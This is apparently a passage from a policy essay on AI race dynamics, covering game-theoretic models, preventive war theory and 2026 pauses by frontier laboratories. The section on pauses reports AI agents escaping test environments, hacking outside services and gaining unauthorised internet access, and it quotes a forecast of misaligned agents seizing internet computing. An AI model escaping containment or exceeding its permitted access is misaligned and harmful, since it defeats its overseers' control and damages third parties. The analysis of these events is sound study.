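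A smaller gap between rivals may reduce the danger. *Safety Not Guaranteed* analyses when states deploy a risky technology before learning how to make it safer. If the rivals are highly adversarial and the laggard is fairly close behind, the laggard cuts corners on safety to gamble for an advantage, and the shared risk falls if it catches up. If they are only moderately adversarial, or the laggard is weak, the laggard leaves the risky technology alone unless it catches up. Two governments could therefore respond differently to the same report of a narrow gap if one fears losing more than the other.

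Telling rivals who is ahead also differs from telling them how to catch up. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) models three laboratories between the point at which AI automates machine-learning engineering and the point at which it surpasses human scientists in every field. The laboratories cross this period in 18 months if they race, and in 69 months if they follow a common rule chosen for their joint benefit. If every laboratory published its capability findings at once, none could get ahead, and all three would voluntarily slow to the 69-month pace.

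The figures illustrate a mechanism and are not a forecast. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed from a published scenario. Gan also notes that real releases are late and incomplete, and that foreign rivals can read them. The mechanism would not even apply to a league table of developers, which would show who was ahead without helping anyone catch up.

There is a little experimental evidence about how people behave when they can see who is ahead. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired participants and had them choose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. A safe choice moved a player forward by 1 step and an unsafe one by 1.5. Unsafe choices also earned more right away, but they raised the player's chance of a setback after winning or tying, up to a maximum of 10%,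 60% or 90% depending on the group. Each race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after every further round.

The researchers' preregistered hypotheses failed. Players facing a maximum risk of 90% were no more careful than those facing 60%, and a player's general attitude to risk didn't predict their choices. Exploratory analysis of 338 participants suggested that players responded to each other instead. They were more likely to choose unsafe development after their opponent had done so, and players who were behind chose it more often than those who were ahead. The effect of position was fragile. In the fullest regressions, the estimated reduction in unsafe choices from being ahead had a *p*-value of 0.048 or 0.113, depending on whether the analysis accounted for a player's first move.

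That pattern fits the idea that laggards gamble, but it doesn't show that hiding the standings would help. Fernández Domingos and Han kept the competitive rules the same for everyone and varied only the maximum risk, so they had no comparison group that couldn't see the standings. Setbacks also fell only on the player who had taken the risk, whereas in the race models one competitor's accident ruins everyone, which gives even a laggard some reason to be careful.

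### Is the frontier close and decisive?

Applying any of this to today's leading developers requires comparing the gap between them with the time a laggard could save by cutting corners. A three-month lead is large if a rival could save only two weeks that way, and small if it could save a year. Gan's calibration allows a rough estimate of that saving. In that calibration, a laboratory at full speed spends 50% of its computing power on capability research and 5% on safety research. If it moved all the safety computing into capability research, it would finish the 18-month period only about 16 days sooner under Gan's formula.

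On those assumptions, a publicly known lead of a few months should calm a race, because the trailing developer could not catch up by giving up safety research. It would be much more tempted to try if the lead were a few days. But the calculation is probably too reassuring, since developers can cut corners in other ways. They might skip months of testing before a release, or use a new model in their own research before they understand it.

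Public rankings of AI models only partly show who is ahead. They usually compare scores, which don't translate directly into months of lead, and they cover only the models that companies have chosen to release. Fudenberg and Koh point out that a firm's internal capabilities may be ahead of its public ones. Two companies whose released models look equal could therefore be far apart, and a company that appears well ahead might have no lead. Evaluators embedded in companies to track their internal progress could reveal the true gap, which could help or do harm.

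Decisiveness is harder still to observe. Gan assumes that racing laboratories devote half their computing power to research, and infers from this how much the prize depends on arriving first. Emery-Xu and colleagues concede that decisiveness is difficult to measure and suggest using competitors' confidence about the path ahead as a proxy. When a technology is new and nobody knows what will work, effort doesn't reliably lead to success, so a lead in resources counts for less than it does when the technology extends an existing one.

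In 2023 they thought that AI was still at the uncertain stage. They cited a survey in which experts, on average, gave a 50% chance that AI would surpass human performance on all job tasks by 2060, and they warned against hype about rapid and certain progress. Expert forecasts are now less reassuring. If developers believe, like the experts in Croxton's article, that superintelligent AI could arrive as soon as 2027, they may also believe that the remaining steps are fairly clear. They would then see the race as more decisive, and publicity about a narrow gap would be more dangerous. However, a short forecast doesn't prove that the path is clear, because a developer might expect a breakthrough soon without knowing who will make it.

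Statements by the leaders of these companies suggest that they want to know what their rivals are doing and would act on it. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, according to Fudenberg and Koh, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. He replied, "I think so." Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed that this would be better, but said that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. If they meant it, information that a rival had really slowed down would be very valuable to both, since it could allow them to slow down too. Learning that the rival was two weeks behind and still working at full speed might make them less willing to do so.

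An evaluator that publishes only reassuring results still reveals when the race is close. If it announces every lead of more than six months and says nothing about smaller ones, developers would soon work out that silence means a close race, which is the news most likely to make them neglect safety. The evaluator has to choose a policy before it knows what it will find, and judge that policy by the average risk across wide and narrow leads.

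## How forecasts of AI's strategic value could start or intensify a race

The race models so far take the value of the prize as given and focus on what rivals learn about each other. A forecast of AI's strategic value changes how much rivals think they stand to win. States that were content to move slowly may then speed up, even if the forecast contains nothing new about who is ahead.

### From a forecast to thinner safety margins

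Suppose a trusted forecaster announces that leading in AI is worth 100 units to a state, when most governments had assumed 40. More states will find it worthwhile to compete. If a serious programme costs 10 units and every entrant has the same chance of winning, up to four states can compete for a prize of 40 without expecting a loss, and up to ten can compete for a prize of 100.

The states already in the race will also spend more. In a standard economic model of contests, a contestant's chance of winning equals its share of total spending, and two equal rivals each spend a quarter of the prize's value. If a forecast raised their estimate of that value from 40 units to 100, each would raise its spending from 10 units to 25 and still have an even chance of winning.

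A bigger prize also makes discoveries more tempting to steal, so governments have more reason to keep them secret. Secrecy in turn makes restraint harder to sustain, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model. Finally, an extra month of testing seems like a bigger sacrifice, because whatever a rival gains in that month is worth more.

Any of these steps could fail. A government that already believed the prize was 100 would learn nothing from the forecast, and a shortage of chips or electricity could prevent extra spending from speeding up development. If a carelessly built system would be useless to its builder, a bigger prize might give the builder a reason to take more care.

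*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) provides some evidence for the first step. It describes exercises in which participants recommended how the US government should respond to the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI). Those who thought AGI would give a first-mover advantage favoured a more aggressive response that would have bypassed the government's usual procedures. But participants defined AGI differently and may have differed in other ways, so the exercises can't show that this belief alone made them more aggressive.

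### Learning the value without the risk

A simple game, with invented numbers, shows how an accurate forecast can do harm. Two states each choose whether to race or hold back. If both hold back, each gets 50 units. If one races alone, it wins a prize worth *V* unless its AI causes a disaster, which has probability *p* and costs both states 200. If both race, each has an even chance of the prize, and the probability of disaster rises to *p*′. The expected payoffs are:

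- Racing alone: *V*(1 − *p*) − 200*p*
- Holding back while the rival races: −200*p*
- Racing against a racing rival: (*V*/2)(1 − *p*′) − 200*p*′

The table shows the payoffs as the states see them under four sets of beliefs. A small prize is 40 and a large one is 100. Low risk means *p* is 2% and *p*′ is 3%, while high risk means *p* is 25% and *p*′ is 35%.

| What both states believe | Both hold back | Race alone | Hold back alone | Both race | Equilibria |
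|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small prize, low risk | 50 | 35.2 | −4 | 13.4 | Restraint or racing |
| Large prize, low risk | 50 | 94 | −4 | 42.5 | Racing only |
| Large prize, high risk | 50 | 25 | −50 | −37.5 | Restraint or racing |
| Small prize, high risk | 50 | −20 | −50 | −57 | Restraint only |

Suppose the prize is large and the risk is high, but both states think that the prize is small and the risk is low. If both are holding back, each gets 50 and thinks that racing alone would bring only 35.2, so neither is tempted to race. Then an accurate forecast corrects their belief about the prize but not their belief about the risk. Racing alone now seems to be worth 94, and each state races whatever it expects the other to do. Each expects 42.5 from the race, which is already less than the 50 it had. Underestimating the risk did no harm while both held back, but now that they are racing,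 the true expected payoff for each is −37.5.

If the states then learn the true risk, restraint is an equilibrium again, since each state gets 50 if both hold back and would get only 25 by racing alone. But racing is an equilibrium too, because each state gets −37.5 if both race and would get −50 by stopping alone. This is an assurance game, in which each side prefers to hold back if it trusts the other to do the same, and otherwise prefers to race. Correcting both beliefs can therefore undo the harm of correcting one, if the states trust each other enough to stop together.

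The order in which the states learn about the risk and the prize therefore matters. If they learn about the risk first, while they still think the prize is small, each does best to hold back whatever the other does. They will then already be holding back when they learn that the prize is large, and neither will gain by starting to race alone. If they learn about the prize first, they will already be racing when they learn about the risk, and a state that stops alone will be no better off.

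Awareness can also be partial because states underestimate the risk or because only one of them understands it. When the prize is large, a state is still tempted to race alone until *p* exceeds one in six. Two states that raised their estimate from 2% to 10% when the true risk was 25% would be much closer to the truth but might still race. If only one state learns the full risk, its rival will race anyway, so the informed state does better by racing too.

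Even full knowledge may not be enough to prevent a race. If the prize were worth 200, racing alone would bring 100 at the high level of risk, and both states would race even though each expected to lose 5 units. In the model in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), states also race towards AGI despite expecting a net loss, because each is more afraid of letting the other get there first. The paper calls this situation the "suicide region" and concludes that voluntary pauses are unlikely to work, since they leave those incentives unchanged. Root (2026) is more hopeful, finding in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* that cooperation may become possible once a model of the race includes the accumulating risks of misuse, misalignment and proliferation.

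The game also assumes, questionably, that restraint is worth 50 units however large the prize is. That makes sense if holding back means giving up the prize. But if it only means collecting the prize later and sharing it, a more valuable prize makes restraint more valuable too. If the value of restraint rose in proportion to the prize, it would go from 50 to 125, and nobody would give that up for the 94 units from racing alone. A forecast that AI will be enormously valuable could therefore have very different effects depending on whether governments think the value will still be there for those who wait.

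### Why a rival might attack

A state that fears losing the race can also try to stop its rival by force. James Fearon's 1995 article *Rationalist explanations for war* explains why the two might fail to make a deal instead. War is destructive, so some division of the stakes would usually leave both sides better off than fighting. But a state that is about to become much stronger can't bind itself to honour today's division once it has the power to demand more. On Fearon's account, the declining state attacks because it fears the peace terms it would later have to accept, even if it doesn't expect to be attacked.

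In Fearon's model, everyone knows when power will shift. Bas and Coe (2012), in *Arms Diffusion and War*, make the timing uncertain, which brings the theory closer to forecasting AI. Suppose two states divide benefits worth 100 units a year. The leader has a new technology and would win a war 80% of the time, but only 40% of the time once its rival has the technology too. A war would reduce each side's benefits by 5 units a year forever, and both value next year's benefits at 90% of this year's.

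Fighting now is worth 75 units a year to the leader, or 750 in total. For peace, the rival can offer at most all 100 units a year until it catches up, after which the leader can expect to keep only 45 a year. If the rival has a 5% chance of catching up each year, that offer is worth about 829 in total, so the leader prefers peace. If the chance is 20%, the offer is worth about 646, so the leader attacks. Under Bas and Coe's formula, the leader in this example attacks if the chance is above about 9%.

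A 5% yearly chance means an average wait of 20 years, and a 20% chance means an average wait of five. A forecast that accurately shortened the leader's timeline from 20 years to five would give it a reason to attack, and one that corrected a false alarm by lengthening the timeline would remove that reason. But if the rival's gain in power were worth less than the combined losses from the war, which are 10 units a year here, the leader wouldn't attack even if it knew that the rival would catch up tomorrow.

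If the rival's yearly chance of success rises as it makes progress, rather than staying constant as assumed so far, the leader may prefer to put off the losses of war and attack only when the rival is close to success. Bas and Coe compare a leader that can see all of the rival's progress with one that can see none of it. The first knows exactly when the rival is about to succeed and has the strongest possible reason to attack at that moment. The second has to rely on a vague estimate, which may never rise high enough to justify a war. The rival therefore has good reason to hide its progress. Bas and Coe suggest that one reason the United States did not fight to keep its nuclear monopoly was that it expected the Soviet bomb to take much longer than it did.

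Applied to AI, this means a very precise forecast of when a rival will finish could also reveal the last good moment to attack. But a state whose progress is slow can benefit from letting others see it. Its leaders would say they were years away whether or not it was true, so rivals will ignore the claim unless someone can check it. Bas and Coe note that such a state may need to let inspectors in to prevent an attack.

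The case for visibility is stronger when the uncertainty is about whether a programme exists. In Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro's 2010 model, as Bas and Coe describe it, a state chooses whether to try to acquire a new weapon, and a rival chooses whether to attack, possibly without knowing if there is a programme to destroy. Suppose the rival would lose 10 units by attacking and 40 by failing to stop a real programme. It will attack if it thinks the chance of a secret programme is above one in four. If the chance is exactly one in four, three out of four attacks would hit a state with no programme.

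If the rival could see every programme as it started, it would have no reason to attack a state that did not have one. It could also threaten to attack any state as soon as that state started a programme, and a state that believed the threat might never start. For AI, this is a reason to favour tools that would reveal a hidden military project. Such tools would help less with the main American and Chinese efforts, because everyone knows these exist and the uncertainty is about their progress.

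Bas and Coe also argue that war is possible before either state has the technology, if one state is much more likely to get it first or if both expect a war once either has it. Uncertainty about what the technology will do makes war less likely. A forecast that AI will be decisive is therefore more dangerous if forecasters also predict which state will get it first.

### Would states fight over AI?

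In a RAND working paper, *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) apply this theory. They conclude that the probability of war is low in absolute terms, and that a state is more likely to attack to keep a monopoly on AGI than to prevent someone else from getting one. According to another version of the study, quoted in the newsletter Import AI, an attack is most likely if leaders believe that AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they expect the change to be fast and the first mover's advantage to last.

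Better forecasting might spread these beliefs, if they are true. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that a state racing to superintelligence seriously risks great-power war unless its rivals don't know how important superintelligence is, the project stays secret, or the rivals think they can still win. Good public forecasts would remove the first protection. The third conflicts with the lesson of the race models, because a rival that is only a month behind and thinks it can still win may skip its safety tests. A rival that is hopelessly behind may instead consider bombing a data centre.

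Ignorance of AI's strategic value has offered some protection against war so far. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that policymakers without direct experience of superintelligence are likely to dismiss it as science fiction. Their complacency may lead them to underestimate the danger of AI escaping human control, but it may also make preventive war less likely. That could change quickly if it became clear that a rival's AI systems were rapidly improving themselves. Leaders might then risk nuclear war, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis.

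Uncertainty can be useful even to states that take AI seriously. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) asks how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not use a decisive advantage against them. If they were very confident that it would gain one and use it against them, convincing them otherwise would be hard and might take technical breakthroughs. If they were unsure, more modest reassurances could keep them from becoming afraid enough to attack. A forecast that removed their doubts about American superiority would make them much harder to reassure.

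Others think uncertainty is the main danger. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of essays from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania, Sarah Kreps argues that states are most likely to miscalculate in the long, uncertain period before AGI arrives. She thinks faster development could be safer if rivals could follow it through published evaluations and estimates of computing power. Elsewhere in the collection, however, Miles Brundage argues that speed itself leads developers to cut corners, and that a state might strike on incomplete information if it thought a rival was about to neutralise its nuclear weapons.

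Kreps is concerned with wars that start because states misread each other. Better information should make those wars less likely, but it could make the kind Bas and Coe describe more likely, in which the leader attacks because it has read its rival correctly. According to RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*, a summary in Spanish and English of related work, uncertainty about AGI might either strengthen the pressure to attack or discourage leaders from taking great risks against an unclear danger.

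The best-known proposal, "mutual assured AI malfunction" (MAIM), is meant to use the fear of preventive attack to create stability. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang describe it in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) explains that MAIM is modelled on nuclear deterrence. Any state that made an aggressive bid for sole dominance in AI could expect its rivals to sabotage the project. If that worked, a shared belief that superintelligence is decisive would help to keep the peace, because states would expect any bid for it to provoke an attack.

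*Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, breaks the argument into three claims: China will expect to lose almost all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence, China will therefore sabotage American projects, and the United States will then back down rather than risk a world war. Essays in Kreps and Brundage's collection give reasons to doubt each claim.

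Fearon, writing there, doubts that AGI would let one nuclear power dominate another. North Korea has 2% of China's population and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make it very hard to invade. To disarm a well-prepared nuclear state, an attacker would have to destroy every submarine, mobile launcher and hidden warhead at about the same time, in an operation it could never test. Even a perfect missile shield wouldn't stop a bomb already smuggled into a city. Fearon accepts that AGI could transform economies and conventional warfare, and that states might respond with costly and dangerous changes to their nuclear forces. But he doesn't expect a leap in military advantage that would justify panic.

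Karl Mueller questions the second claim. China might be content to let American companies reach AGI first, then copy their work and try to use it better. Sabotage would then be counterproductive, and espionage would be more useful. On the third claim, Mueller points out that the United States already pays for armed forces designed to deter China. Its leaders might find it cheaper to threaten retaliation than to protect every laboratory and power line, and they might carry out the threat. Sabotage could also be hard to trace, which would weaken any threat to punish it.

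If Fearon is right, the forecast of a decisive prize is wrong, and better reasoning would make war less likely by correcting it. But Mueller adds that leaders act on what they believe. A government that wrongly expected a disarming strike could still attack to prevent one, so an accurate assessment helps only if leaders accept it. Forecasters could also specify what kind of advantage they mean. "AI will double a country's economic growth" and "AI will let a country disarm its rivals" are both forecasts of great strategic value, but only the second gives a nuclear-armed country reason to fear for its survival.

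Some analysts would rather reduce the threat that a rival's success would pose. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) argues that the United States should put avoiding disaster ahead of winning the race or slowing it down. It recommends a more resilient AI industry and better ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled weapons. In Bas and Coe's model, measures like these would reduce the expected shift in power, and therefore the incentive to attack, even if a forecast of when the rival would succeed were perfectly accurate.

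Drawing on the RAND study, Import AI asks whether experts should tell policymakers everything about how powerful AI may become or mostly avoid the subject. The value-and-risk game suggests telling them about the dangers at the same time or earlier, but knowing the dangers can also give a state more reason to attack a rival. In the game, if a state knew only that the prize was large, stopping a racing rival by force would be worth 51.5 units before counting the cost of the attack, because the state could then race alone. If it also knew the true risk, success would be worth 87.5 units, because it would escape a race that it expected to end badly.

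Fully informed states have less reason to race, so they may never face that choice. But if one races anyway, the other has more reason to attack than it did when it underestimated the risk. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr notes that a state might fear both subjugation by a rival with superintelligence and the threat superintelligence itself could pose to humanity. He proposes reducing the danger of war through mutual restraint, assurance and resilience.

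## Racing or restraint: how governments and laboratories reacted to news of powerful technology

In the models, rivals speed up when they learn that AI is valuable, can slow down when they learn that it is dangerous, and can do either when they learn who is ahead. History offers only a rough test of this, because leaders usually learn several things at once and we can't observe what they would have done without the news. Even so, the order of events sometimes rules out an explanation.

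### Two older alarms

In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter to President Roosevelt that the physicist Leo Szilard had helped write. It warned that a chain reaction in uranium might make extremely powerful bombs possible. It also reported that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovak mines it had taken over, which hinted at German interest in the technology. Roosevelt first responded by forming a committee with $6,000 for experiments. Serious spending came only after British scientists concluded in 1941 that a bomb small enough for an aircraft to carry was feasible, and after the United States entered the war.

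The Manhattan Project continued after the fear of a German bomb had faded. In late 1944 an American intelligence mission found papers in Strasbourg showing that Germany was nowhere near a bomb. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the project around that time, because he had joined only to deter Germany, but almost all of his colleagues stayed. The first test took place in July 1945, two months after Germany surrendered. The United States was still fighting Japan and had spent close to $2 billion on the project, and some officials were already thinking about the Soviet Union. Any of these could explain why the work continued.

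In the late 1950s many American officials and politicians feared a "missile gap", wrongly believing that the Soviet Union would soon have far more intercontinental missiles than the United States. Bad reasoning caused this early harm, so it doesn't count as a backfire, and better reasoning should have fixed it. By September 1961 satellite photographs had led American analysts to put the Soviet force at 10 to 25 launchers, down from earlier projections of well over a hundred. The United States still went on to deploy 1,000 of its new Minuteman missiles. The air force wanted them, and John F. Kennedy had campaigned for president on closing the gap.

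The correction may also have done harm. In October 1961 Roswell Gilpatric, the deputy secretary of defense, announced that American nuclear forces were far stronger than the Soviet ones. Some historians think this exposure helped persuade Nikita Khrushchev to put missiles in Cuba the next year. If they are right, accurate news about relative position led the weaker side to gamble, as some of the race models predict. But Khrushchev also wanted to protect Cuba from invasion and to counter the American missiles in Turkey, and he might have sent the missiles even without the speech.

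### Laboratories that began with a warning

Some of the people who took early warnings about AI most seriously went on to build it. Shane Legg already thought that advanced AI could endanger humanity when he founded DeepMind with Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman in 2010. Legg and Hassabis met Peter Thiel, one of their first investors, through a conference that Eliezer Yudkowsky had helped start. Yudkowsky was among the first people to argue at length that such systems might kill everyone. In 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that Yudkowsky had helped DeepMind get funding and had played a critical role in the decision to start OpenAI.

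Google bought DeepMind in 2014. In 2015, Sam Altman told Elon Musk in an email that humanity almost certainly couldn't be stopped from developing AI, and that it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. They and others announced OpenAI that December.

A warning about risk can lead people to start a laboratory because it also implies that the technology is valuable, since a machine that could overpower humanity would have to be extraordinarily capable. Another reason is that the founders trusted themselves more than they trusted their rivals. Suppose Google, working alone, would have a 20% chance of causing a disaster, and a more careful newcomer would have a 10% chance. If the newcomer joins and is equally likely to finish first, the average risk falls to 15%. But if competition makes both of them hurry and adds 5 points to each one's risk, the average returns to 20% and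 the outcome, good or bad, arrives sooner. Founders who fully accepted the warning could still disagree about how much risk competition would add.

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021 on a similar theory. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, hopes for a "race to the top", in which a successful and careful company leads others to copy its precautions. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, accepts that this works better for the leading company, and that "being ahead also accelerates the field". As evidence that it works, he says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and that those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that by racing to superintelligence to lead the race to the top, Anthropic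 induces others to run both races. That is not worthwhile if Anthropic's safety standards are too low, as thezvi believes they are.

The warnings seem to have influenced who founded these laboratories and when, but it is unclear whether they brought powerful AI much closer. Some well-funded laboratory would probably have aimed at general intelligence anyway, since from 2012 neural networks were winning image-recognition contests and large companies were competing to hire the people who could build them. Altman's post about Yudkowsky is also limited evidence, because it is only a few lines long and dates from more than seven years after the events.

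### Forecasts that reached Washington

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness* in June 2024. He argued that AGI by 2027 was strikingly plausible, that superintelligence would soon follow and give its owner a decisive military advantage, and that China could steal the key secrets from badly guarded American laboratories. He also wrote that nobody yet knew how to control such systems. Readers could learn about the technology's value, the rivals' relative positions and the risks from the same essay.

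Five months later the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. The timing is almost the only evidence that this was an example of the race mechanism, though it looks like one, with officials acting on the value and the rivalry and overlooking the danger. Congress created the commission to study the security risks of America's economic relationship with China, so its members had reason to see AI as a contest whether or not they had read Aschenbrenner. Congress did not set up the programme. The closest equivalent was the Genesis Mission, which President Trump ordered in November 2025 and compared to the Manhattan Project in urgency. It uses AI to speed up scientific research and doesn't aim to build AGI.

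*AI 2027*, a detailed scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, has two endings. In one, the United States and China keep racing and the AI systems kill nearly everyone. In the other, the leading American company slows down in time. In May 2025, Vice President JD Vance told the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat that he had read it. When Douthat asked whether the government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control, Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause as well.

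Vice President JD Vance read *AI 2027*, a forecast in which racing causes catastrophe, and still worried that pausing would let a rival get ahead. This is what the assurance game predicts for a player who understands the danger but doesn't trust the other side to stop. But it isn't good evidence that *AI 2027* made Vance keener to race, because he had told a summit in Paris two months before it came out that hand-wringing about safety would not win the AI future. If the scenario changed his mind at all, it may have moved him a little towards caution.

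Experiments could separate these explanations, but few have come close to doing so. Participants in the RAND exercises already held their beliefs about AGI when they arrived. In 2024, Ross Gruetzemacher, Shahar Avin and colleagues reported lessons from 43 sessions of Intelligence Rising, a game in which players run governments and AI companies. They found that races were destabilising, that players often reached international agreements but struggled to keep them, and that an unexpected crisis could change the course of a game. These findings are the observations of the people who ran the sessions. To measure the effect of information, researchers would have to randomly assign officials to receive a briefing on value, on position or on risk, or no briefing, and then compare what they recommend.

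### Pauses after accidents

The clearest acts of restraint so far came in 2026, and most followed something going wrong. In July, a group of OpenAI's models broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked five services, including the AI model host Hugging Face, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI says it immediately paused some uses of its frontier models inside its research systems, including runs that could execute code. It also says that meeting its new security standards has meant "great cost and delays to frontier research".

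In August OpenAI announced that it had also paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, on the latest models it meant to deploy. That pause lasted two weeks, while the company's largest planned run stayed on hold longer. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* gives two reasons: the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that Astra, an upcoming model, might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in OpenAI's safety framework. Smaller training runs and evaluations continued.

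Another pause came in September, when OpenAI stopped training frontier models after a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the company had teams of AI agents try to escape from its research environments, and that they found previously unknown flaws that let them reach the live internet. OpenAI fixed those flaws and restarted training on 1 October after 11 days. By then it had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* reports that the company also barred internet access during frontier training. But the outside evaluators METR and Redwood Research later reported several new vulnerabilities in its internal system.

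OpenAI says the September pause put it at a real competitive disadvantage, according to the Chinese business outlet Yicai's *两大AI巨头同日呼吁放缓AI研发* (2026). In the 2013 race model, a laboratory in a close race would not have accepted that disadvantage. But lawsuits, regulators and angry customers all give a company reason to stop when its agents are breaking into other people's computers. It would have to repair its systems even if it cared only about winning. The pauses are therefore weak evidence that a forecast of danger alone would slow anyone down.

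These cases are better evidence about evaluations. OpenAI learned of Astra's possible hacking ability from preliminary evidence, before anyone had used the model to do serious damage. Earlier in the year, Anthropic had held back Claude Mythos Preview because it was unusually good at hacking, which the UK government's AI Security Institute confirmed in its own tests. According to *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post by Tech Trenches, Amodei later wrote that Anthropic had kept Mythos back from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Both developers acted on information about risk that came from testing, which is one of the things advocates of better collective reasoning hope to improve.

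One objection is that good tests may prevent the small disaster most likely to cause a lasting slowdown. If Anthropic had released Mythos early and criminals had used it to rob a bank or break into a ministry, the public might have demanded much stricter rules. I think this argument deserves some weight, since the accidents of 2026 changed companies' behaviour more than years of warnings had. But nobody can choose the size of an accident in advance, and a government might respond to a hacked ministry by taking over the laboratories and speeding them up. A test result that delays a release also reduces the harm straight away.

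In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) combines an incident with a forecast to argue for slowing the growth of AI capabilities. One reason he gives is that AI has been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it is increasingly able to help build its successors. The other is the Hugging Face attack, which he concedes is easy to dismiss because it hurt nobody and did little economic damage. But he worries that in 6 to 12 months a more capable and similarly misaligned group of agents might take over much of the internet's computing and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

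That last step is a forecast, and without it the attack would be just an embarrassing security failure at one company. He also relied on METR's investigation of how the agents had behaved. Forecasts and incidents are therefore less distinct than people usually suggest, because even after an accident gets people's attention, they still have to reason about what it means for the next model.

Amodei says he saw little sense in pausing in 2023, when AI systems were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones. He now thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Altman and Musk endorsed his proposal to slow down within days. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, Musk expected research to continue at the same speed while companies kept new capabilities from the public. That would reduce misuse,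 but it would do little about the risk of a laboratory losing control of a system it uses internally, and it would make it harder for rivals to tell who was ahead.

Self-interest could also explain the essay. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when its chief executive asked everyone to slow down. A general slowdown benefits the leader if it keeps rivals from catching up. This doesn't explain why the trailing companies agreed, unless they also saw some danger or thought they would lose nothing by agreeing.

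### A delay without an accident

Anthropic's next step fits the pattern less well. In November Amodei disclosed that the company had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. It wanted time to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as saying the delay was "not due to any safety or security incidents". Yicai reports that Anthropic is moving more than 100 extra employees to safety-related work, has found and fixed over 18,000 security problems in its internal systems, and will wait longer if it misses its standards in January.

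Amodei calls a six-week delay very substantial, because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If a rival were three months behind, the delay would use up about half of Anthropic's lead. It would matter less if Anthropic's other research continued in the meantime and improved the eventual training run.

This is the best case so far of a laboratory giving up time because of a danger it expected rather than one it had just suffered, but it isn't a clean test. The Hugging Face attack had happened only a few months earlier, and Amodei had named it as one of his two reasons for slowing down. Protecting the weights also protects Anthropic's lead, which a thief could hand to a competitor, so a company that cared only about winning might accept the same delay.

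Tech Trenches raises a more basic doubt, since nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule or can check when training starts. Anthropic had already disclosed the delay in October, in the risk section of the prospectus for its share sale. A false statement there would carry legal risk, so the blogger accepts that the company probably did move something. But Anthropic described the delay to investors as a cost, then described it to the public as safety leadership in the essay, eleven days after the shares began trading. The shares rose about 7% on the morning the news came out. Index funds had to buy them that day, so the rise doesn't show that investors liked the delay, but there was no sign that they feared it either. Anthropic also kept releasing products, including two new models ten days before the listing.

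Anthropic now requires itself to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for research meant to make later models more capable. Safety work is exempt, and the company decides what counts. It wants Congress to make every frontier laboratory wait 60 to 90 days. The difference is perhaps a rough measure of how much longer a company would wait if it knew its rivals had to do the same.

OpenAI published a proposal on the same day as Amodei's second essay. According to Yicai, the proposal would limit how far AI may surpass human intelligence, raise that limit as safety techniques matured, and require developers to prove they had adequate safeguards before crossing each new threshold. A week earlier, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested that "perplexity" might be the key to coordinating a slowdown. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is when it predicts text, and better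 models score lower. A model with a perplexity of 8 is about as unsure as if it were choosing between eight equally likely words.

According to Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI chief scientist thinks ‘perplexity’ might be the key*, Pachocki's proposal came as two pieces of news, neither about an accident, were alarming many people in the industry: a proof of the Riemann hypothesis and a report on AI speeding up AI research. The news coincided with more talk of limits, whereas a simple version of the race mechanism would predict that evidence of such powerful systems makes developers hurry. Perhaps people who expect AI to improve itself see a leap in capability as a sign of risk. However, talk of limits may not lead to restraint, and the timing doesn't prove that the news prompted the proposal.

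### Governments that want both safety and the lead

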